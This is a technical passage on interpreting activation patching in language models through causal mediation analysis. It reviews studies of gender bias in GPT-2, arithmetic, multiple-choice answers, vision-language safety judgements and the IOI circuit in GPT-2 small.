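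Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example under 327,680 combinations of settings to see how much this can matter. With a yes-or-no outcome, the mediation formula was wrong by at most 0.04, but an error of that size can be large relative to the effect. In the worst case, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, missing about two thirds of it.

Researchers can sometimes identify natural effects without assuming cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez note that Robins and Greenland did so for cases with no interaction in any individual, where the drug's direct effect on a patient is the same whatever amount of aspirin the patient takes. That approach doesn't help much with neural networks, where interactions are common and often what researchers want to measure.

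### A crossover trial for a network

Robins and Greenland concluded that checking cross-world independence would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which researchers observe a person under one treatment, restore the original conditions, and then observe the same person under the other treatment. This is rarely possible in medicine, since drugs have lasting effects and patients age, recover or learn from the first treatment.

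Robins and colleagues explain that, to observe a mixed outcome, researchers would have to give a person the reference treatment and record the mediator, then give the same person the other treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. Noising follows the same steps.

A frozen network's weights stay the same from run to run. If the software also clears anything it has kept from earlier prompts, each run starts from the same state, with no carryover. The researcher can therefore compute Y(a, M(a')) for every pair of prompts instead of inferring its average from other cases, which changes the role of each assumption.

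| Assumption | Study of patients | Patching a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | has to hold for aspirin that patients chose | true by construction |
| Positivity | every combination has to occur in the data | unnecessary, as the researcher creates the combination |
| No confounding | researchers adjust for background characteristics | unnecessary, as the researcher sets both the prompt and the component |
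| Cross-world independence | researchers have to assume it | unnecessary, as both values come from the same pair of prompts |

Cross-world independence can easily be false for a network, but patching still gives the right answer. Suppose the figures from the drug example describe a component that is on for 0.2 of reference prompts and 0.7 of clean prompts. On clean prompts, the model answers correctly 0.4 of the time with the component off and 0.6 of the time with it on. Suppose the reference prompts that turn the component on come from difficult pairs, for which the model answers the clean prompt correctly only 0.2 of the time with the component on. Difficulty doesn't affect accuracy when the component is off, or whether the clean prompt turns the component on.

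Noising then gives an average of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the total indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18. The mediation formula still gives 0.10, because it uses the average success rate of 0.6 for pairs where the true rate is 0.2. Researchers who have only records of ordinary runs have to use the formula or a similar method, and they face the same confounding problem as epidemiologists.

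The same example shows why the prompts should be matched. If a researcher took the component's value from a randomly chosen reference prompt instead of the paired one, the average would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the effect would again be 0.10. Nabi and Benkeser call this kind of quantity an interventional effect, in which each unit gets a random draw from the mediator's distribution. Medical researchers use interventional effects because they don't require cross-world independence. But they measure something different, the effect of changing the mediator's distribution, and in this example the interventional effect is little more than half the natural effect.

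### What a researcher still has to assume

Running the network repeatedly gives the value of Y(a, M(a')) for a particular pair of prompts, component and outcome. This value is the answer to the researcher's question only under further assumptions.

The two prompts should differ only in what the researcher means to change. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender the sentence suggests, but it also removes an occupation. A head that carries information about occupations could therefore have an indirect effect in a study of gender.

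The mediator has to be a well-defined unit. When Vig and colleagues studied attention heads, they replaced the attention weights, which determine how much information a head takes from each position in the text. Other researchers replace a head's output, which also depends on the content at those positions. Both groups could report an effect "through the head" but get different numbers.

The mixed state has to be meaningful. A patched run may combine activations that no real text would ever produce together. Its output is still a fact about the network, but it may reveal little about how the network normally works. Later experiments in this literature try to check whether it does.

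The metric has to capture the behaviour being studied. In one version of their study, Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", which they intended as a gender-neutral singular. They acknowledge that the word could also refer to a group of people, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", and that their measure cannot distinguish the two uses.

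The prompts have to represent a stated population. Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples. An average over these examples describes short sentences about common professions and might not hold for conversations about the same professions. How precisely the sample estimates the population average is a separate, statistical question.

Finally, the runs being compared must use the same random draws, if there are any. A single pass through a language model normally involves no random draws, but generating text does, because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the runs use different draws, chance accounts for part of the difference between them. The component's value may also come from a different continuation of the text, which makes the result closer to an interventional effect than a natural one.

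Only the last of these affects whether the calculation gives the natural effect for the chosen prompts. The others affect what a researcher can conclude from the result.

### The recanting witness

In medicine, some mediation problems are unsolvable even if cross-world independence would otherwise be plausible. This can happen when the treatment changes a third variable, L, that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, the drug might change how well patients sleep, which affects both how much aspirin they take and how fast they recover.

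Computing Y(a, M(a')) requires L to take two values at once. The mediator must have the value it would have without the drug, which depends on L(a'). The outcome also depends on L directly, and because the patient is on the drug, that direct path uses L(a). Avin and colleagues called such a variable a recanting witness in 2005, likening it to a witness who tells two different stories.

Researchers never see both L(a) and L(a') in the same patient, so measuring L does not solve the problem. For example, let L be 0 or 1, let the mediator equal L (M = L), and let the outcome be 1 only when both are 1 (Y = L × M). Suppose the treatment changes no one's L in one population and flips everyone's in another.

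| | L never changes | L always flips |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion with L = 1 under a' | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportion with L = 1 under a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of Y(a) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of Y(a, M(a')) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 0.5 |

Any experiment that observes each person under only one treatment gives the same results in both populations, but the effect through the mediator is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Andrews and Didelez describe exceptions. Researchers can still identify the natural effects if, for instance, all the relationships are linear or L(a) is a known function of L(a').

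Nearly every attention head in a transformer has recanting witnesses, because earlier layers supply input both to the head and, through the residual stream, to everything after it. If recanting witnesses prevented identification in networks as they do in studies of patients, researchers could measure natural effects only for components at the very start of the network.

This does not matter when the researcher can run both prompts. In the run on a', the model computes the head's output from L(a'), and the researcher stores it. In the run on a, the researcher replaces the head's output with the stored one, while L(a) still passes along the bypass. In the example above, this gives L(a) × L(a') for each pair of prompts. Averaging over pairs gives the correct values, 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second.

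*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends this to any set of routes. It describes a function, Treeify, that makes separate copies of any part of the computation whose result feeds into more than one later part. In the expanded network, each route from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. The researcher gives the clean prompt to the copies on some routes and the reference prompt to the rest. For a network without randomness, the output is then exactly the one in Pearl's path-specific effect. L no longer needs two values, because separate copies of it feed the mediator and the outcome.

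In practice, researchers can use stored activations instead of building the expanded network. Wang and colleagues study the route from one head, the sender, to chosen later components, the receivers. They replace the sender's output with its output from the other prompt, hold the other attention heads at their original values, and record the resulting inputs to the receivers. They then run the original prompt again, changing only the receivers' inputs to the recorded values. This excludes every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another attention head.

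The researcher still has to decide which routes to count as indirect. The natural direct effect includes the route from the prompt through L to the output, because that route bypasses the mediator. A researcher who regards L as part of the same mechanism as the mediator might instead count this route as indirect and patch L and the mediator together. The resulting indirect effect is also computable, but it measures what passes through either L or the mediator rather than through the mediator alone.

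### Separable effects

Robins and colleagues propose a way to study mediation without mixed outcomes. They observe that in Pearl's argument for natural direct effects, a manufacturer changes the drug and nobody intervenes on the mediator.

Their example is smoking. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette causes them only in other ways. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still take in the rest. Their rate of heart attacks would be the average of Y(a, M(a')), where a is smoking and a' is not smoking. The effects of the two parts of a cigarette are called separable effects. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to people in an ordinary trial and check the rate that the mediation formula predicts.

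For a language model, the equivalent would be a third prompt, run without patching. "The male nurse said that" combines the occupation from the reference prompt with the gender from the clean one. If a head responded only to gender, and everything that bypasses it responded only to occupation, the score on this prompt would be Y(a', M(a)). The model would be reading normal text, so no mixed state would arise.

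These conditions almost never hold for one component of a transformer, because the word "male" enters the residual stream, where later components can use it without going through the head. Patching is therefore better suited to questions about parts of the network, and separable effects to questions about parts of the input, such as how much of a change in the output comes from gender and how much from occupation.

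Robins and colleagues also consider a more detailed version, in which each direct connection from the treatment to another variable gets its own treatment value. They caution that these separate values may have no meaning in medicine, because there may be no way to split a treatment so finely. A researcher can easily split the treatment this way in a network, but doing so does not remove a recanting witness, because L has only one connection from the treatment and would still need two values. Treeify deals with this by copying L as well.

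### Can a rerun answer a counterfactual question?

Researchers disagree about how much these advantages matter. Vig and colleagues argue that rerunning a model on the same text avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same unit under two treatments.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question: which things occur together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They place activation patching on the second level and argue that counterfactual claims, which are on the third, "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

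In one of their examples, a prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request, and a third-level question is which change to the model's activations would have made it refuse. Yet they accept that an experiment on that prompt can support the conclusion that a given change would have caused a refusal in that run. That conclusion is close to what Vig and colleagues claim.

Joshi and colleagues say that showing a component was necessary for a particular output requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For natural effects, the researcher already has this model, because the network's code determines how every component responds to its inputs and the definition of the effect determines which prompt the bypass carries. Vig and colleagues seem to be right on this narrower point. Wu and Wang's ordering also supports them, since knowing each unit's outcome under every treatment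 is enough to answer questions on all the lower levels. Patching provides those outcomes for one pair of prompts at a time.

Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives the correct answer to a counterfactual question, and mention the residual stream as a possible obstacle. That may depend on what the question means. Someone might ask what the output would have been if the prompt had led the head to a different value. Whatever changed the head's input would probably have changed the bypass too, whereas patching leaves the bypass unchanged. The natural indirect effect is defined to exclude the change in the bypass, so patching measures that effect but doesn't answer the broader question.

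Their warning is more convincing for claims about concepts. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that seems to represent sentiment, using only texts in which sentiment and topic change together. Rerunning the network on those texts can't show which of the two the feature represents, and neither can access to the network's code, which doesn't contain labels for human concepts. The researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other, which is the sort of controlled data Joshi and colleagues have in mind.

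### The effect and the mechanism

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. One cause was wording such as "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. A patching experiment can show that a set of components affects a behaviour without showing that it is the only such set.

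Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a section on identification assumptions in 10 interpretability papers and found none. They report the same result for a larger set of 30. They argue that papers often present a successful test, such as a large patching effect, as though it established a causal claim, without stating the assumptions that connect the two. They judged that five of the 10 papers did this and three more did it in part.

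The audit is weaker evidence than it appears from these counts. Lin and Liu selected the 10 papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Six of these papers discussed some assumptions, though none gave them a section. The two people who coded the set of 30 saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, so they had little chance of finding a section on assumptions, which would normally appear in the main text. They agreed on just 57% of the papers when rating how well each disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their samples cannot show how common the problem is in the field.

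Lin and Liu say that activation patching assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Their list is useful, but estimating a natural effect requires only the assumption about the metric. The indirect effect through a head is well defined even if other heads carry the same information. If a patch activates a dormant circuit in a later layer, that circuit's contribution is part of the effect, because the definition lets later components recompute their outputs.

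The assumptions about other routes and dormant circuits matter when a researcher claims that a component is the mechanism behind a behaviour. Running the network correctly on the stated prompts is enough to measure the effect, but to support the claim about mechanism, the researcher also has to rule out other components that could do the same job and show that the patched run reflects how the model normally produces the behaviour. If the claim covers new prompts, it needs evidence from those as well.

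The OR network (Y = h + r − hr) illustrates the difference, because h and r each have a pure indirect effect equal to the total effect. Both values are correct, but h and r can't each be the only mechanism. Noising either one alone has zero effect, which is why Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions before concluding that a behaviour depends on a component.

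## Experiments that exchange activations between matched prompts

Patching a component in both directions gives all four outcomes for a pair of prompts, which are enough to calculate both indirect effects and the interaction. Researchers often patch in only one direction, which leaves one of the indirect effects unknown. The conclusions an experiment can support therefore depend on which runs it includes, as well as on its prompts, component and outcome.

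### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. They ran one experiment on neurons and another on attention heads, using different prompts for each.

The neuron experiment uses the 2,873 short sentences about professions. The treatment replaces a profession with "man" if it is stereotypically female and with "woman" if it is stereotypically male. The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. A neuron in this study is one number in the vector that represents the profession word at a given layer.

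In the nurse example, where the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1, the total effect is

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Dividing by the starting ratio gives strongly stereotyped professions a lot of weight in the average. If the ratio for "nurse" had started at 1, the same final ratio would have given a total effect of only 12.1. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect is 129 for stereotypically female professions, 15 for stereotypically male ones and 112.3 overall. A copy of the model with random weights has a total effect of 0.12, so the bias comes from training.

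The attention experiment uses Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test whether software uses gender stereotypes to identify who a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he", and the outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

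The effects here are much smaller, with GPT-2 small averaging a total effect of 0.25 on Winobias and 0.10 on Winogender. Vig and colleagues calculated these averages after dropping every prompt with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the rest. This left only prompts on which the model shows the bias, 87 of the 160 in Winobias. Over all 160, the total effect was 0.115, less than half the filtered average.

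### Groups of heads and neurons

Vig and colleagues also patched groups of heads. They built up a group one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the group's indirect effect the most. In GPT-2 small on Winobias, 10 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144 together, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5.

Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect when added, so the result for all 144 includes heads with opposing effects. Fewer than 10 heads might also be enough, because the procedure never removes a head after adding it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search on the IOI task, using GPT-2 small and five models of the same size trained from different random seeds. For each model, the study takes the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tests all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. The list of 14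 might omit a head that matters only in combination with others, but the study also tests every pair among the 144 heads.

In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons add up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. The second number equals the total effect, as it would in any network, because the neurons include the word's embedding, the vector the network starts from. Replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so no path bypasses the patched neurons and the natural direct effect is zero. The embedding also helps explain why only 4% of neurons were enough to match the full effect, since more than half of that 4% came from the embedding and the first hidden layer.

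Vig and colleagues interpret the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 as synergy between neurons. But their proportional scale could produce a gap of this size without any interaction between neurons on the logit scale. Suppose many neurons each raise the logarithm of the ratio by a small, independent amount, for a total of 4.7. Together they multiply the ratio by about 110, but the proportional changes from patching them one at a time add up to only about 4.7. The sum also counts some effects more than once, because a change to an early neuron acts through later neurons that are also in the sum. We therefore can't learn much from the comparison about how strongly the neurons interact.

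### Why direct and indirect effects nearly added up

For attention heads, the natural direct effect plus the pure indirect effect came close to the total effect, both for the top individual heads and for all heads patched together. Patching all heads still leaves a path around them in this experiment, because the pronoun's own vector differs between the two prompts. In every model except the smallest, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

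The sum equals the total effect exactly when the pure and total indirect effects are the same. Vig and colleagues compared these two effects for every head and every Winobias example, and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78. The two therefore agree well on average but can differ for a particular head and prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between heads' average pure and total indirect effects on gender-bias prompts.

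The direct and indirect effects on Winobias are nearly additive partly because they are small. If a head multiplies the ratio by 1.10 and its bypass multiplies it by 1.12, the total effect is 0.232 of the starting ratio, and the separate effects add up to 0.22. With factors of 10 and 11, the total effect would be 109 and the separate effects would add up to 19. Near-additivity on Winobias is therefore weak evidence that the effects would be nearly additive on prompts where they are larger, such as those about professions.

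Vig and colleagues computed both direct and indirect effects for each attention head, so they had all four outcomes and could have reported the interaction. Their results support the conclusion that, on the filtered prompts, changes in attention mediate most of the pronoun's effect and that a few heads in the middle layers contribute the most. Their neuron results are pure indirect effects, so testing whether a particular neuron is necessary would also require a run in which the model reads "man" while that neuron keeps its "nurse" value.

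The pattern was similar in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. It was less consistent in BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words and have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens. BERT-large's total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, depending on the scoring method.

### A scale on which the effects always add up

Ban and colleagues chose their definitions so that the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect. Their models read two sentences and judge whether the first entails the second. In the reference version, the first sentence does entail the second, as with "John and Mark smiled" and "John smiled". The treatment replaces "smiled" with a randomly chosen ambiguous predicate, such as "built a house", which could mean that the two men built one together rather than one each. The outcome is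 the log odds of "not entailed" against "entailed".

The experiment used 164 reference pairs and 164 ambiguous pairs to test six models from the DeBERTa and RoBERTa families, all fine-tuned on this kind of judgement. DeBERTa-base had an average total effect of 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. For the other five models, the average ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. An effect of 0.86 means the ambiguous predicate multiplies the odds of "not entailed" by about 2.4.

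These shifts almost never changed the models' answers. All six models judged every ambiguous pair to be entailed, except for one pair with RoBERTa-large. Counting only changed answers would therefore have shown almost no effect to decompose.

Ban and colleagues measured each neuron's total indirect effect by running the ambiguous sentence with that neuron set to its value from the reference sentence. In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, where the total effect was 0.86, resetting one neuron in the first layer reduced it by 0.67. Across the models, the most influential neurons were mostly in the middle layers. In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge and RoBERTa-large, the top 1% of neurons in a layer could account for the entire total effect.

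There is no run on the reference sentence with the neuron set to its value from the ambiguous sentence. Without one, we can't tell whether the neuron in the first layer could produce most of the shift alone or only in combination with the rest of the network.

The treatment also changes more than distributivity. "Built a house" differs from "smiled" in meaning and has more tokens. Ban and colleagues replace a neuron's value at all token positions at once, but the positions don't line up one to one when the predicates differ in length. Choosing predicates at random averages out the peculiarities of individual verbs, but not a systematic difference such as ambiguous predicates being longer.

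### Arithmetic and pairs with the same answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for the parts of a model that compute the answer to questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?". Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They used 1,200 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair differed only in their numbers. The pairs covered the four basic operations, with six phrasings per operation and 50 pairs per phrasing. The mediator was the output of a whole MLP or attention block at one token position.

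They patched activations from one question into the run on the other, which gives a pure indirect effect. Let r be the answer to the question that supplies the activation and r' the answer to the question the model reads. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, they measured

½ · [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r') − P*(r')) / P*(r') ]

The largest effects came from the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, and from attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question and that the late MLPs compute the answer from them.

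To test this, they used pairs with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. An MLP that carries only the answer should have the same output for both questions, so patching it should do nothing. The late MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of their measure of MLP importance on ordinary pairs, but only 4.4% on pairs with the same answer. The early MLPs at the positions of the numbers still had a large effect. This makes sense even though the total effect on the answer should be small, because a patch that changes 25 to 14 but leaves the 7 alone effectively makes the model add 14 and 7.

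The formula probably exaggerates the drop. When the two answers are the same, it reduces to

(x − 1)² / 2x

where x is the factor by which the patch changes the answer's probability. A 10% rise then scores about 0.005. On an ordinary pair, a 10% rise for r and a 10% fall for r' score about 0.11. Small effects therefore shrink much more than large ones. There is better evidence in the layers themselves. At the last token, the MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 19 and 20 for ordinary pairs and in layers 14 to 18 for pairs with the same answer. The formula doesn't readily explain this shift, and it is what we would expect if layers 19 and 20 carry the answer.

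The late MLPs' share was similar in three other models, at 33.5% to 43.2%. In GPT-J it was only 8.7% when the model had to find a number already in the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. These percentages are shares of a sum of logarithms over all MLPs and positions, not of the total effect, because one MLP's effect can pass through another.

Stolfo and colleagues did not run the patch in the opposite direction, but this matters less here than in most studies. They drew both sets of numbers in the same way, so neither question is a natural baseline and each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. If the outcome is log P(r) − log P(r'), exchanging the two questions turns the pure indirect effect into the total indirect effect. Over many pairs, the two effects therefore have the same average, and the average interaction is zero. Individual pairs could still have large interactions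 with opposite signs, which can't be detected without the reverse run.

### Multiple-choice answers

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked whether a model answering a multiple-choice question first picks an option and only later works out its letter. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 100 simple questions about colours and 2,365 school science questions.

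The two prompts in a pair differ in where the correct answer is. Two options exchange either only their letters or only their texts. The mediator is the residual stream at the line breaks that follow these options. Wong and colleagues replaced either the whole vector or only its component along one direction. They found this direction by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to classify the option just read as correct or incorrect.

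They patched clean activations into the reference run and divided the change in the correct letter's logit by the total effect, so a score of 1 means full recovery. They also varied where they put the activation by matching options either by letter or by text. One of the two matches always puts the activation back at its original position, and the other moves it.

| What differs between the prompts | Where the activation goes | Llama, whole vector | Llama, one direction | Qwen, whole vector | Qwen, one direction |
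|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | same position | 1.02 | −0.01 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Letters | other option | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Texts | same position | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Texts | other option | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Only the rows marked "same position" report natural indirect effects, because measuring one requires setting a component to the value it takes on the other prompt. The other rows show the effect of replacing one option's activation with another's.

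Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the letter, because patching it works when they match options by letter and fails when they match by text. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the direction only marks an option as correct. In that case, if the letters move and the texts stay, the correct text is in the same place on both prompts, so the mark has the same value and its natural effect must be close to zero. Patching it into the other option marks the wrong text as correct, and that text now has the letter that was right on the clean prompt. The same reasoning predicts both results for exchanged texts.

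In Llama, when the texts differ, replacing one direction recovers 0.75, while replacing the whole vector that contains it recovers only 0.18. Replacing the rest of the vector must therefore reduce the effect of replacing the direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rest of the vector is inconsistent with the surrounding text.

These are all pure effects, which support the claim that changing the mark can change the answer, at least when the texts differ. To learn whether the model depends on the mark, a researcher would have to put the reference value into the clean run. Because the outcome is the logit of a single letter, a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also look like recovery.

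### Safety verdicts in vision-language models

Vision-language models take both an image and a text as input. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) studied how three of these models judge images and texts that are dangerous only in combination. One image shows a protective railing at the edge of a drop. Combined with the prompt "Can I stand behind the railing?" it is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes the combination unsafe. The dataset has 57 pairs like this, plus 60 in which only the image changes, for example to show a different traffic signal.

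Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether the combination was safe. The outcome was the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only options. The mediator was the full residual vector after one layer, either at the changed part of the input or at the last token. They patched in both directions and divided each effect by the total effect.

For the pairs with different prompts, patching the changed word had nearly the full effect in early layers and almost none in late ones. Patching the last token showed the reverse. Any transformer would produce these two extremes, because the changed word's vector contains the whole difference between the prompts until attention moves information from it to other positions, and after the last layer the model computes its answer from the last token's vector alone. The informative result is the layer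 at which the effect shifts to the last token. With safe activations patched into the unsafe run, the last token's average effect first exceeded half the total effect at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen, 19 of 28 in InternVL and 26 of 48 in Gemma. In the opposite direction, the layers were 45, 19 and 25.

With the safe combination as the clean input, these two patches give the interaction for each pair:

interaction = (recovery in the safe run − recovery in the unsafe run) × total effect

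Anyone with the results for each pair could calculate the interaction at every layer without further runs. The similar crossing points suggest that both indirect effects become large at about the same depth, but the two effects could still differ in size at other layers.

The samples are small because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues kept only pairs that a model judged correctly and required the two prompts to line up token by token. This left 26 to 36 pairs with different prompts and 15 to 25 with different images. Because only correctly judged pairs were kept, the results describe how the models reach correct verdicts and may not apply to their mistakes. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the editing software also changed pixels outside the intended region, so the effect that bypasses the edited region partly reflects accidental differences.

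### What the model sees and what it knows

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the image fixed and changed the question. For example, a model shown a blue strawberry was asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?". They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 recoloured images and measured the logit difference between the usual colour and the colour shown. They analysed only images for which a model answered both questions correctly. This excluded many images, because the models answered the "usually" question correctly for only 18% to 56% of them.

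They patched every head and every MLP at the last token in both directions. They combined each head's two results into a score and selected the heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. These were 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. This small percentage is weak evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, because the same cut-off would select about 5% of heads even if the scores were normally distributed. Better evidence is that most heads had scores near zero.

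When Lietzow and colleagues patched the whole residual vector at the last token, activations from the "here" run could remove the usual colour at earlier layers than those where activations from the "usually" run could produce it. They conclude that models report what they see by default and need additional computation to report what they know. If we treat "usually" as the clean prompt, the total indirect effect is larger than the pure one at these earlier layers, so the interaction is positive. This is the AND pattern, in which producing the usual colour requires both the last token's vector and whatever later layers read from the rest of the prompt. The pattern is consistent with their conclusion, but it doesn't show which information the model computes first.

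*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar experiment that changes the image instead. Nine models receive an image of a blue banana, while one layer's activations are replaced with those from a run with a yellow banana. Replacing them at every position has to give the total effect, as it did for all of GPT-2's neurons, so replacing them only at the image positions is more informative. In the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, this changed 97% to 101% as many answers as replacing all positions, compared with 70% in Qwen2-VL.

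The image and text positions together make up the whole layer, so replacing only the text positions gives the natural direct effect that bypasses the image positions. This replacement changed at most 2% of answers in any model. In Qwen2-VL, nearly 30% of the full effect therefore appears only when both sets of positions change. Some of this interaction may come from measuring the effect by counting changed answers, since two shifts that are each too small to change an answer can change it together.

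## Experiments on dependence and compensation between components

Most patching studies patch in only one direction, so they don't measure the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They averaged each head's pure and total indirect effects over the prompts, ranked the heads by each effect, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that denoising and noising give the same ranking.

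In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the reference prompt changes one word between singular and plural, and 0.603 for gender bias. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the reference prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. Both IOI results come from the same model and task, so the choice of reference prompt must account for the difference.

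Similar prompts give similar rankings because they tend to keep the interaction small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the effect of distance within single prompt pairs by gradually moving the patched activation of each of six IOI heads from its clean value to its reference value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The number of changed words predicts this distance poorly. In the Greater-Than task, the model receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The reference prompt changes only "32" to "01", but the correlation was 0.513. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

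These correlations may exaggerate the disagreement about important heads, because they cover all heads and most heads have very little effect. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for example, the heads ranked 52nd and 63rd by pure effect differ by about 0.001 logits. The heads with large effects are therefore worth examining individually.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues attributed most of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the groups work as follows:

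- Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
- Three duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Four induction heads send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads left at "went".
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the signal to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
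- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Two negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower their logits.
- Eight backup name mover heads contribute more when the name movers are missing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three new names in each reference prompt. The table gives averages for nine heads, with their ranks among all 144 heads. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

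| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
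| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 can raise the logit difference by 2.575 when the rest of the network runs on the reference prompt. Removing its contribution from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. The negative name movers probably explain part of the gap. They lower the logits of names they attend to, and "Mary" does not appear in the reference prompt, so they are much less able to counteract L9H9 there.

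Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, but the total effect ranks them too low. They rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect and between 15th and 128th by total effect. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by total effect would keep three of these four and lose L9H0. They would also lose L9H6, one of the three main name movers, because the model does slightly better without that head's clean output.

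The pure effect misses a different set of heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by total effect, but only L5H5 does by pure effect. These heads help determine which name the model should not output. Restoring their signal in the reference run can't make the model favor "Mary" over "John" by much, because neither name is present for the name movers to copy. The effect requires both the signal and the names, as in an AND gate.

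The averages are precise, but the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's rank therefore reflects its average effect over the set of prompts and may be quite wrong for any one of them.

### Ablating sets of heads

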